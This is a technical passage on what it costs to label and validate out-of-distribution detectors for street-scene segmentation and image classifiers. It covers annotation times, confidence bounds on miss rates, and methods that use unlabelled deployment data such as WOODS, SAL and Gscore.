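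A tester can tune a CIFAR-10 detector to a chosen false alarm rate on one set of ID images and check that rate on another. To measure the miss rate, the tester needs OOD datasets from sources not used in tuning, and a separate miss rate for each dataset.

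## Street scenes: what annotated training data and validation data cost

The CIFAR tests needed almost no labelling, but the classifiers' training labels were simple too, with just one class name per image. The gap between training and test labelling is much wider for a self-driving car. Its vision system often relies on a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, and people have to label every pixel of its training images. A test of the car's out-of-distribution detector may need only one label per image, either in or out of distribution. If a whole recording comes from outside the conditions the car was built for, all its images can share the same label.

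This argument is right about labelling, and the difference is large, but it leaves out the cost of obtaining the images. It also does not hold when the unfamiliar thing is a single object on an otherwise ordinary road.

### Annotation time per image

Cityscapes is a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. Each image has about two million pixels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that fine annotation took more than 1.5 hours per image on average, including quality control. The annotators drew polygons from the back of the scene to the front, so that they traced each boundary only once. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. The dataset also has coarse annotations, which are rough polygons that leave out the areas near boundaries and took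 less than 7 minutes per image.

*Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) reports similar numbers from a small timing exercise on another driving dataset, BDD100K. The researchers labelled ten images each way and needed about 75 minutes for a fine annotation and 7 for a coarse one.

Annotators can now start from a draft made by software, but the recent timings of such work come from other types of image. For street scenes, *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) still uses the original annotation times of 90 and 7 minutes. Fernández-Moreno, Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications*, had experts label 82 microscope images of steel both from scratch and by correcting machine-made drafts. Using the drafts cut the total time from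 170 hours to 37, or from about 124 minutes per image to 27. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), an expert outlined snow avalanches in 25 radar images with and without such help, which cut the median time by 60%.

If street scenes allowed the same savings, a 90-minute annotation would take between 20 and 36 minutes. The savings would probably be smaller, because street scenes have many more classes and many small objects. In each type of steel image, two classes cover more than 95% of the pixels, so a draft that gets those two right needs little correction. The 37 hours also appear to exclude the time an expert spent choosing the best of five drafts for each image, because the annotation tool started timing only when the expert opened the task.

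The drafts can need a lot of checking. In a road-scene project from the same year, Tahves, Bellone and colleagues (2026, *SAM-Enhanced Segmentation on Road Datasets*) used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network for outlining objects, to turn existing bounding boxes into pixel masks. They inspected 6,400 results by hand and accepted 2,300, or 36%. At that rate, getting 5,000 usable images would require about 13,900 inspections. The accepted images would also be a biased sample, because SAM has trouble with small, distant and partly hidden objects, and images with many such objects are the most likely to be rejected.

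### Three ways to label 5,000 images

The total cost of a dataset is the sum of collection, labelling and checking:

$$C = R\,c_{\text{rec}} + U\,t_{\text{label}} + M\,t_{\text{check}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of recordings and $c_{\text{rec}}$ is the working time each one takes. $U$ is the number of labeled items (images or whole recordings), and $M$ is the number of images that someone checks afterwards.

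Take 5,000 images, the size of the finely annotated part of Cityscapes. The 1.5 hours for full annotation is a published figure. The other times are assumptions:

- The images come from 50 recordings, each of which takes two people an eight-hour day.
- Entering a provenance label, with a note of the place, camera and weather, takes five minutes per recording. Someone then looks at 300 of the images as a spot check.
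- Looking at an image and answering yes or no takes ten seconds. Fernández-Moreno and colleagues quote 4.1 seconds for an image-level label in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but a street scene has more small things to look over. A second person repeats every yes-or-no check.

| Option | Collection | Labelling | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class for every pixel, by hand | 800 h | 7,500 h | included in labelling | 8,300 h |
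| A class for every pixel, from machine drafts (assumed 20–36 min) | 800 h | 1,630–2,980 h | included in labelling | 2,430–3,780 h |
| One provenance label per recording | 800 h | 4 h | 1 h | 805 h |
| One yes-or-no check per image | 800 h | 14 h | 14 h | 828 h |

When the recordings already exist, provenance labels are about 1,500 times cheaper than full annotation by hand, and yes-or-no checks are about 270 times cheaper. Including the cost of collecting new recordings reduces both ratios to about ten. A company that trains a driving model will often have plenty of ID footage already, from the places it trained for, but it may need a new trip to collect OOD images from another country or climate.

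The two cheap options also suit different criteria. A provenance label works for a criterion that applies to the whole recording, such as a country, a camera or a type of weather. It is little help in finding unknown objects, because a drive through an unfamiliar country still shows mostly roads, cars and people. A person who looks at each image can search for unknown objects but will overlook some. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who searched the 500 Cityscapes validation images again found 11.1% of the visible objects missing from the original annotations. Many of the missing objects were small or hidden, and the original annotators had far longer than ten seconds per image.

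### How many images a miss rate needs

Suppose a detector misses $k$ of $n$ independent OOD images. The estimated miss rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 30 misses in 300 images, the estimated miss rate is 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so narrowing it to one point takes about 3,460 images.

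This formula fails for good detectors. With three misses in 300, it gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%, and a miss rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which Penquitt and colleagues use for their rates of missing objects, avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For three misses in 300 it runs from 0.3% to 2.9%.

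If the detector misses nothing, there is a simpler calculation. A detector with a true miss rate of $p$ catches all $n$ independent images with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector is tested on 300 images without a miss, the result supports the claim that its miss rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of below 0.1% takes 3,000 images without a miss. With one miss, the tester needs about 470 images to support the 1% claim.

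*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the reliability levels that international safety standards set for parts that operate only occasionally, which allow between one failure in ten uses and one in 10,000. If a detector counts as such a part, because it has to work whenever something unfamiliar appears, showing that it meets the strictest level would take about 30,000 independent OOD images without a miss. At ten seconds each, one person could look through them in 83 hours, so labelling would be affordable, but the tester would still have to find that many independent examples.

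Goldman and Tsotsos think calculations like these have little justification, because the intervals assume a random sample and people who build image datasets collect whatever they can photograph or download. Their objection is strong for miss rates, which have no definite population to sample from, but weaker for false alarms. They accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its images change little from year to year. A company that records every trip of a test fleet is in much the same position, at least for the routes that fleet drives.

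### Thousands of frames from one drive

The Cityscapes camera recorded 17 frames per second, so ten minutes of driving produced about 10,000 images. At 50 km/h the car moves 80 centimetres between frames. Neighbouring frames show the same objects in the same light through the same lens, and a detector that misses a crate in one will probably miss it in the next.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. With $m$ frames per recording and a correlation $\rho$ between the detector's results on two frames from the same recording,

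$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Thirty recordings of 100 frames give 3,000 images. If we assume that $\rho$ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 59 independent images. If the detector misses nothing in the test, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%, whereas treating all 3,000 images as independent would give 0.1%. Taking 1,000 frames from each recording instead of 100 would raise the effective number of images only from 59 to 60.

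Published test sets differ widely in this respect. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) introduced two sets of road images with unusual objects and counted the distinct scenes in these and several earlier sets. The last two columns below use their counts to give the upper bound, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, on the miss rate of a detector that finds the objects in every image. In the first of these columns, each image counts as an independent item, and in the second, each scene does.

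| Test set | Images | Scenes | Kinds of object | Bound by images | Bound by scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | 0.2% | 21% |
| LiDAR guided Small Obstacle | 491 | 2 | 6 | 0.6% | 78% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | 0.9% | 31% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

RoadAnomaly21 is the smallest set, but it gives by far the tightest bound when scenes are counted. Counting scenes is too strict for RoadObstacle21, where 31 kinds of object appear in eight places, so a reasonable figure lies between its two bounds. LostAndFound has fewer kinds of object than scenes, and its 1,203 images add much less.

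The usual remedy is to spread the images out. For the coarse part of Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues took one image every 20 seconds or 20 metres, whichever came first. They also assigned each whole city to the training, validation or test set, so that no street could appear in more than one set. A tester who already has dense video can compute the confidence interval by resampling whole recordings instead of single frames.

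Full annotation takes less time per frame when frames overlap. For *KITTI-360* (2021), a dataset of suburban driving, annotators labelled a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street instead of each image. A batch of about 240 frames took around three hours, or 45 seconds per frame. The frames in a batch show the same stretch of road, however, and each new stretch takes about another three hours.

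### Rejecting pixels on four driving datasets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested how a detector behaves on whole datasets recorded in different places from the training data. They used three segmentation networks that other researchers had trained on Cityscapes. These were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, one built on ResNet101 and the other on the smaller MobileNet. They ran the networks on Cityscapes and three other driving datasets: KITTI-360, from Karlsruhe; A2D2, which Audi recorded in southern Germany; and BDD100K, which they divided into American and Israeli images.

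The detector applies Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance to single pixels, with three changes. It uses the network's outputs instead of feature vectors. Each of the 19 classes has its own covariance matrix, which Henriksson and colleagues computed from up to a million correctly classified training pixels. The detector measures the distance to the mean of the class that the network predicts, rather than to the nearest class mean. It rejects the prediction if that distance exceeds a threshold.

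Lowering the threshold rejects more pixels, which should leave fewer mistakes among the rest. Henriksson and colleagues measure this trade-off with two quantities. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that still receive a prediction. Risk is one minus the intersection over union (IoU), the usual accuracy measure in segmentation. For a class with $TP$ correctly labelled pixels, $FP$ pixels that the network wrongly gave that class and $FN$ pixels of the class that it missed,

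$$\text{Risk}=1-\text{IoU}=1-\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

They then assume two requirements, a risk of at most 15% and coverage of at least 50%. If some threshold satisfies both, they treat the dataset as in-distribution for that network. The table shows the coverage that remains once the risk is down to 15%.

| Evaluation set | Images | IoU before rejection, three networks | Coverage, PSPNet | Coverage, DeepLab with MobileNet | Coverage, DeepLab with ResNet101 |
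|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | 80–82% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 training | 49,004 | 72–76% | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 12,276 | 71–75% | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | 53–69% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, USA | 3,281 | 47–57% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 362 | 42–57% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The BDD100K images are labelled with the same 19 classes as the Cityscapes benchmark, but the networks have to reject nearly every BDD100K pixel to meet the risk limit. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that overlapping label categories don't make data in-distribution. They mention differences in the scenes and in the camera, which doesn't always face forward in BDD100K, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

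Some of the apparent errors on A2D2 may come from the annotation. Its annotators used finer categories, such as a separate class for drivable cobblestones, and Henriksson and colleagues matched classes only by name. They acknowledge that this seems to have hurt the results more than they expected. DeepLab with ResNet101 failed on A2D2, but would have passed if the risk limit had been 15.24% instead of 15%.

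Labelling by provenance would have given a different result for KITTI-360. Henriksson and colleagues first counted every dataset except Cityscapes as an outlier set, because the location, the camera or the labelling rules differed. Yet two of the three networks passed on both parts of KITTI-360, and the third passed on one part and failed on the other. Unlike a label based on provenance, a label based on a network's competence can therefore change with the network. All 61,280 KITTI-360 images come from a single city, so they provide little evidence of how the networks would perform in other towns.

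The distance score performed worst where it was most needed, with its AUROC falling from about 0.88 on the Cityscapes validation images to between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K. For PSPNet, stricter rejection raised the risk on several datasets, because the detector was discarding correct predictions. These figures are favourable because the researchers tried 60 thresholds for each image, spread over the range of distances in that image, which they note a moving car couldn't do.

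*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) presents the trade-off as a way for safety engineers to set requirements for a neural network. This is useful because a limit on risk is easier to write into a safety case than an AUROC. But computing the risk requires the correct class of every pixel. Henriksson and colleagues could run the study cheaply because others had already annotated all four datasets. A carmaker that wanted the same curve for a new city would have to pay for task annotation there.

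### An unknown object needs its own mask

A whole-image label is also too crude when a mostly familiar scene contains one unfamiliar object. If a detector flags an image because of an odd shadow but misses the mattress on the road, a yes-or-no test counts that as a success. The tester needs a mask, which marks the object's pixels.

These objects are small. In the validation images that the Fishyscapes benchmark took from LostAndFound, Chan and colleagues counted 0.23% of pixels as anomalous and 81% as ordinary, with the rest excluded. Even if a detector caught 95% of the anomalous pixels and flagged just 5% of the ordinary ones, only about one in 20 of the pixels it flagged would be anomalous. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) therefore ranks detectors by average precision, which reflects this imbalance, and also reports the false positive rate.

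One part of Fishyscapes gets its masks with almost no new annotation. Blum and colleagues cut objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes out of Pascal VOC, a photograph collection whose annotators had already outlined them, and paste them into Cityscapes scenes, using the outlines as masks. For another part, a script collects new pictures with transparent backgrounds from the web every three months, and people only have to remove unsuitable ones. A detector may react to traces of the pasting, so Blum and colleagues blur the edges of the web objects and adjust their brightness and colour. They also include real photographs to expose detectors that rely on those traces.

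The real photographs took more work. They come from LostAndFound, a dataset of objects filmed on streets and in car parks with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Its makers had annotated only the objects and a rough outline of the road, so Blum and colleagues relabelled the pixels as object, known background or "void" (excluded from the test). They removed sequences in which the supposed hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both. They also thinned out the repetitive sequences, labelling at least every sixth image. This left 100 images for validation and 275 for testing. According to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), all the original images behind Fishyscapes show daytime scenes in clear weather.

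For RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues labelled anything that clearly fits a Cityscapes class as ordinary and anything that fits none as anomalous. Someone still has to decide whether a van is a kind of car, or whether a mountain in the background counts as unknown. They labelled mountains, water, street lights and unclear cases as void, and at least three people reviewed each labelled image. For RoadObstacle21, they avoided much of this work by testing only the road surface, where any object counts as an obstacle whether or not the network knows its class. This simplifies labelling but tests a different task, because an obstacle detector should flag a pedestrian on the road and a detector of unknown objects shouldn't.

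Drafting labels with software helps less with unknown objects than with ordinary ones. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark with 12,661 frames of laser-scanner data, uses a pretrained network to propose a label for each point, which people then correct. The network can propose only the usual classes, so human annotators still have to label the unknown objects. A tool like SAM can outline an object without identifying its class, but it works less well on small and distant objects, and many road hazards are both small and distant.

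### Finding the objects

Annotators need images of unfamiliar objects before they can draw masks. Suppose a car meets one such object every 500 kilometres, though the real figure depends on the roads and on what counts as unfamiliar. Collecting the 300 independent examples that would support a 1% miss rate then takes 150,000 kilometres of driving, or 3,000 hours at 50 km/h. If people watch the footage at four times normal speed, the search takes another 750 hours. That is 2.5 hours of searching per object, more than Cityscapes spent on labelling every pixel of an image.

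An engineer might use a detector to search the footage and have people look only at what it flags. This works for collecting examples, but it biases any measurement of that detector, because the objects it misses never reach the test set. Searching with a different detector reduces the bias but doesn't remove it if both detectors miss the same objects.

Chan and colleagues avoided long searches by collecting the RoadAnomaly21 images from the web and taking 222 of the RoadObstacle21 images themselves. The rest of RoadObstacle21 came from an earlier project, *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), for which researchers photographed their own obstacles because existing data showed too few kinds of road and object. Staging or downloading scenes greatly reduces the cost per example, but the resulting miss rate applies only to the objects the testers selected.

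The segmentation network still needs annotated data, whichever of these tests is used. At 1.5 hours per image, annotating the 2,975 training images in Cityscapes takes about 4,460 hours, and annotating the 2,025 validation and test images used to measure the network's own accuracy takes another 3,040. The Mahalanobis detector also uses the training annotations. Coarse labels can reduce the annotation time. The Cityscapes experiments in *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* still gave reasonable accuracy when half the annotations were coarse. Annotating the training images that way would take about 2,400 hours.

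## Unlabelled deployment data: what it can and cannot validate

Staged and downloaded scenes are cheap, but they contain only the objects that the testers chose. Operators of a deployed system can record the unknown inputs it receives in use, also at almost no cost. For example, a postcode reader receives thousands of pictures each day, and a few will show insects or coffee stains. These recordings come from the population that the detector has to handle, but they have no membership labels to show which of them are OOD.

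Engineers can use unlabelled recordings from deployment to train an OOD detector, and even to find the better of two detectors. To measure how many OOD inputs a detector misses, they need people to label a sample of the recordings.

### Training a detector on the mixture

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe deployment data as a mixture of two distributions:

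$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}+\pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of ID inputs, $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of whatever OOD inputs the system meets, and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD. They call data from this mixture "wild". They assume that the ID part of the wild data has the same distribution as the labelled training data.

If a detector has a false alarm rate $a$ and a detection rate $d$, the share of wild inputs that it flags is

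$$r=(1-\pi)\,a+\pi\,d$$

If an engineer holds $a$ at 5%, the first term stays constant and $r$ can rise only if $d$ rises. The engineer can therefore train a detector to flag as many wild inputs as possible while keeping its false alarm rate on known ID data at 5%. This requires neither the value of $\pi$ nor labels for the wild inputs. WOODS, the method Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose, trains a neural network this way, with a second limit that stops its classification accuracy from falling far.

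They simulated the wild data with familiar benchmarks. They used half of the CIFAR-100 training images as labelled ID data and mixed the other half, unlabelled, with OOD images, which made up 10% of the mixture. In the main experiments, the OOD images in the mixture and in the test came from the same dataset. In a second series, the OOD images in the mixture came from a collection of 300,000 assorted small pictures. The table gives miss rates (FPR@95) for WOODS.

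| Test outliers | Same source in the mixture | Assorted pictures in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 11.5% | 54.3% |

The Mahalanobis score, which used no wild data, missed 59.6% on average, so most of the benefit of wild data disappears when the unknowns in the mixture differ from those in the test. Training the network for half as many rounds in the second series may explain a little of the gap.

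The first column is similar to ODIN's results after tuning on the test source, but it is easier to justify here because deployment data is supposed to resemble what the detector will meet next. If the unknown inputs stay the same, the first column is a fair forecast. The second shows what can happen when a new kind arrives. The simulation is still probably easier than real deployment, because a single kind of unknown makes up a tenth of all inputs, while a real system is more likely to meet many kinds, each rare. Rarity alone makes the task harder. With the assorted pictures as both the mixture's outliers and the test outliers, the miss rate was 45.0% when they made up half of the mixture and 62.5% when they made up 5%.

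Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first pick likely outliers from the mixture and then train on them. Their method, SAL, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data. For each training image, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that records how the classifier's error on that image changes with each weight. Average these lists.
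2. Compute the same list for each wild image, treating the classifier's own prediction as the correct label, and subtract the average.
3. Find the single direction in which these differences are largest over the whole wild set. Give each image a score equal to the square of its difference along that direction.
4. Set a threshold that about 95% of ID images stay below. The wild images above it are the candidate outliers.
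5. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled ID images from the candidates.

When the outliers in the mixture and the test came from the same source, SAL missed 1.9% of them on average for CIFAR-100, against 7.8% for the best version of WOODS. Harder unknowns reduced the advantage of both methods. When the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 were ID and the other 50 were OOD, SAL missed 29.7% and WOODS 41.3%, although the mixture contained images from those same unknown classes. SAL is also sensitive to the source, even between two versions of the same photograph collection. When Du and colleagues put cropped TinyImageNet pictures in the mixture and tested on resized ones, SAL missed 43%. When they swapped the two versions, it missed 19%.

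Du and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the errors of the filtering step. These hold if the wild data's gradients differ enough from those of the ID data, and the bound on missed outliers depends on $\pi$, which an operator doesn't know. The bounds explain why the method can work, but an operator can't use them to calculate a miss rate.

Tests outside the CIFAR datasets still rely on artificial mixtures. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, says WOODS makes the most realistic assumption of the methods it compares. But the study's wild set combines held-out plant pictures with images from ImageNet-O, a dataset made for testing OOD detectors, and few growers are likely to take pictures like the ImageNet-O images.

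The original results also relied partly on labels, because Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose their training settings using held-out images they knew to be ID or OOD. An operator with only wild data couldn't have done this.

### Why the flagged share doesn't give the miss rate

An operator can count the flagged share $r$ and estimate the false alarm rate $a$ from ID data, as in the CIFAR-10 case. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, $\pi$ and $d$:

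$$d=a+\frac{r-a}{\pi}$$

Suppose $a$ is 5% and the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, so $r$ is 10%. Very different situations fit these figures equally well.

| OOD share | Detection rate | OOD inputs caught | OOD inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 100% | 526 | 0 | 474 |
| 10% | 55% | 550 | 450 | 450 |
| 50% | 15% | 750 | 4,250 | 250 |

Recording more inputs makes $r$ more precise but doesn't show which row is correct, so the operator still can't tell whether the detector is perfect or misses 85% of the unknowns.

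The flagged share sets a minimum for the OOD share. Since $d$ can't exceed 100%, $\pi$ must be at least $(r-a)/(1-a)$, or 5.3% here. This minimum holds only if the false alarm rate is still 5%. If a new camera has doubled it to 10%, the same 1,000 flags could all be false alarms. If the rate is still 5% and the detector flags exactly 5% of the inputs, either there are no OOD inputs or it flags them only as often as familiar ones.

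Comparing two detectors is easier. If both have the same false alarm rate, the difference between their flagged shares is

$$r_1-r_2=\pi\,(d_1-d_2)$$

so the one that flags more wild inputs also catches more OOD inputs. If the first detector flags 10% and the second 8%, the first is better, but by an unknown amount. At an OOD share of 5.3% the detection rates are 100% and 62%, while at 50% they are 15% and 11%.

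In an appendix, Katz-Samuels and colleagues turn this into a procedure for choosing a detector's settings without OOD labels. The engineer takes the candidates that meet the false alarm limit on held-out ID data and picks the one that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs. With high probability, the chosen candidate's miss rate exceeds the best candidate's by no more than a margin that shrinks as the two samples grow. The margin is proportional to $1/\pi$, so it is ten times wider when 1% of inputs are OOD than when 10% are. The guarantee is relative to the other candidates, so if all of them miss at least 85% of OOD inputs, the chosen one will too.

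### Labelling flagged and accepted inputs

People can supply the missing information by labelling a random sample of the flagged inputs and another of the accepted ones. If $q_f$ is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD and $q_a$ is the share of accepted inputs that are OOD, then

$$d=\frac{r\,q_f}{r\,q_f+(1-r)\,q_a}$$

In the earlier example, the detector flags 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs and accepts 9,000. Suppose people check 300 of each and find 165 OOD inputs among the flagged ones (55%) and 15 among the accepted ones (5%). Scaled up, that makes 550 caught and 450 missed, so the estimated detection rate is 55%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 42% to 67%. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the misses from only 15 inputs. Checking 500 accepted inputs and 100 flagged ones would narrow the interval to about 45% to 65% with the same 600 labels.

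If flagged inputs go to a person anyway, the labels from that review give the 550 catches but not the 450 misses, which are all among the inputs that nobody checked. In principle, the false alarm rate can be used to estimate the misses. At a rate of 5%, the 450 false alarms that reviewers find imply 9,000 ID inputs, so the remaining 1,000 are OOD.

This calculation is too sensitive to the false alarm rate to be useful. If the true rate is 4.8%, the 450 false alarms imply 9,375 ID inputs, leaving 625 OOD ones and a detection rate of 88%. If it is 6.4%, they imply only 7,031 ID inputs and a detection rate of 19%. After calibration on 999 images, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3.6% and 6.4%, so an engineer couldn't rule out either result.

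Checking accepted inputs takes many labels when unknowns are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it accepts 9,425 of 10,000 inputs, and only 20 of those are OOD. A random sample of 300 accepted inputs would contain none more often than not. Finding about ten would require checking around 4,700, which takes 13 hours at ten seconds each. That is still far less work than annotating a training set, if a person can recognise an unknown input in ten seconds.

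### Choosing which inputs to label

Sending people the inputs most likely to be OOD can save labels. SAL's filter selects such inputs without human labelling, and its results show how much checking them could help. In a mixture of CIFAR-100 images with 10% textures, Du and colleagues found that the filter picked 70% of the textures and 3.7% of the ID images. In 10,000 such images, it would pick 700 textures and 333 ID images, and miss 300 textures. A person who checked the selected images would find an OOD image about two times in three, instead of one time in ten with random sampling.

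Filtering this way, like using a detector to search driving footage, works for collecting examples but produces a biased test set. Here, the test set would lack the 300 textures that the filter left out.

The tester can choose selectively and still get an unbiased estimate if every input has a known chance of selection above zero. Each labelled input then counts as one divided by that chance. Suppose the 9,000 accepted inputs contain 300 OOD inputs among the 1,000 closest to the threshold and 150 among the other 8,000. The tester checks one in four of the first group and one in 50 of the second:

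| Group | Inputs | Checked | OOD found, on average | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 1,000 | 250 | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| All other accepted inputs | 8,000 | 160 | 3 | 50 | 150 |

The weighted total is 450 misses, which is correct. If the tester forgot the weights and treated the 410 checked inputs as a random sample, they would estimate about 1,710 misses, and the detection rate would appear to be 24% instead of 55%. If the tester checked only the first group and assumed that the second contained no unknowns, the detection rate would appear to be 65%.

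Weighting makes the estimate sensitive to chance. The three OOD inputs in the second group represent 150, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 50. A selection rule that concentrates on inputs near the threshold makes the estimate even less reliable for those far from the threshold, which the detector accepts most confidently.

### Gscore: predicting performance from the shape of the scores

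The flagged share reduces all the scores to a single number. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023) use more of the information in the scores to predict a detector's performance on an unlabelled test set. They start from the observation that the scores usually form two peaks, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs. The detector separates the two groups better when the peaks are further apart.

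Their most accurate version works as follows:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the detector's scores on held-out ID images.
2. Divide the unlabelled test set in two. Images whose scores fit this distribution well enough count as ID and the rest as OOD.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the scores in each group, and measure the distance between the two. This distance is the Gscore:

$$G=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

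4. Predict the miss rate or the AUROC with a straight line, $\theta_1 G+\theta_0$.

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. To fit the line, they needed many test sets on which they knew the detector's true performance, so they collected 200 public datasets, called Gbench, whose subjects include butterflies, faces, satellite pictures, medical images and surface cracks. CIFAR-10 was the main ID set. They fitted the line on 150 of the datasets, each mixed with ID images, and tested its predictions on the other 50.

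The typical error (root mean square) was between 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points for FPR@95 and between 3.6 and 4.1 points for AUROC, depending on the detector. When an existing method for predicting a classifier's accuracy was applied to this task, its errors were 12.7 points for FPR@95 and 5.9 points for AUROC. The reported errors for this existing method are the same for all four detectors, which is hard to explain if the detectors' true results differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

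An error of four percentage points is acceptable for spotting a detector that has stopped working, but too large for a safety claim, because a true miss rate of 5% could easily be estimated as 1% or 9%.

The method replaces the missing equation with the assumption that $G$ has the same relation to performance in deployment as in the 150 datasets. This assumption can fail if the OOD inputs come from several sources. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images of house numbers, and the detector separates the two groups perfectly. Now add 1,000 OOD images with the same score distribution as the ID images. At the usual threshold, the detector misses 95% of the new images, and its overall miss rate rises from zero to about 48%. But the new scores fall under the ID peak, so $G$ and the predicted performance hardly change. The outliers in each Gbench test set come from a single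 dataset, so the reported errors include few cases of this kind.

The ratio of ID to OOD images also matters. The standard test sets had equal numbers of each. The correlation between $G$ and performance stayed high for ratios between 1:10 and 10:1, but fell as the ratio approached 100:1, or about 1% OOD inputs.

Zhang and colleagues describe the evaluation as unsupervised because the new test set has no labels. Fitting the line still requires membership labels, but these are easy to get for public datasets because they only record which dataset each example came from. Zhang and colleagues leave the comparison of many detectors on one fixed test set to future work.

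### Detectors built without class names

The methods so far need no labels on the wild data, but WOODS and SAL both learn from class labels on the ID data. Some detectors use no labels at all. They train on a task that needs no annotation, such as recognising that two altered pictures come from the same photograph, and then measure how far a new input lies from the training data. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such detectors can fail completely.

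Their proof supposes that an input consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The substitute task depends only on $x_1$, while the class depends only on $x_2$. The network turns the input into a representation $z$ that keeps just enough information for its task. Then

$$I(x_2;z)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(y;z)=0$$

where $y$ is the class and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The representation contains nothing about the class, so no score computed from it can separate known classes from unknown ones. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness. Training only on the known classes doesn't help, because selecting inputs by $x_2$ leaves the distribution of $x_1$ unchanged.

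Photographs of faces come close to this situation. A network can match two altered copies of a photograph by the person's hair and features without using the expression. If the classes are expressions, a detector built on that network may treat an unknown expression as familiar.

Exact independence is rare, and real networks often keep more information than their task requires. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the argument with Fano's inequality, a standard result that the lowest possible error in predicting the class rises as the information about it falls. Experiments are still needed to measure how badly a particular detector fails.

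For these they propose a test called Adjacent OOD. They pick a quarter of a dataset's classes at random as OOD, train on the rest, and repeat this with three different splits. Liang and colleagues had split CIFAR-100 at random into known and unknown classes eight years earlier, though Yang and colleagues consider the test new. They add datasets whose classes look much more alike: seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The table gives AUROCs for some of their detectors.

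| Detector | Class names used in training | Expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | yes | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Matching altered pictures, Mahalanobis distance | no | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Predicting rotation, Mahalanobis distance | no | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Filling in masked parts of the picture | no | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned pictures | only in captions | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

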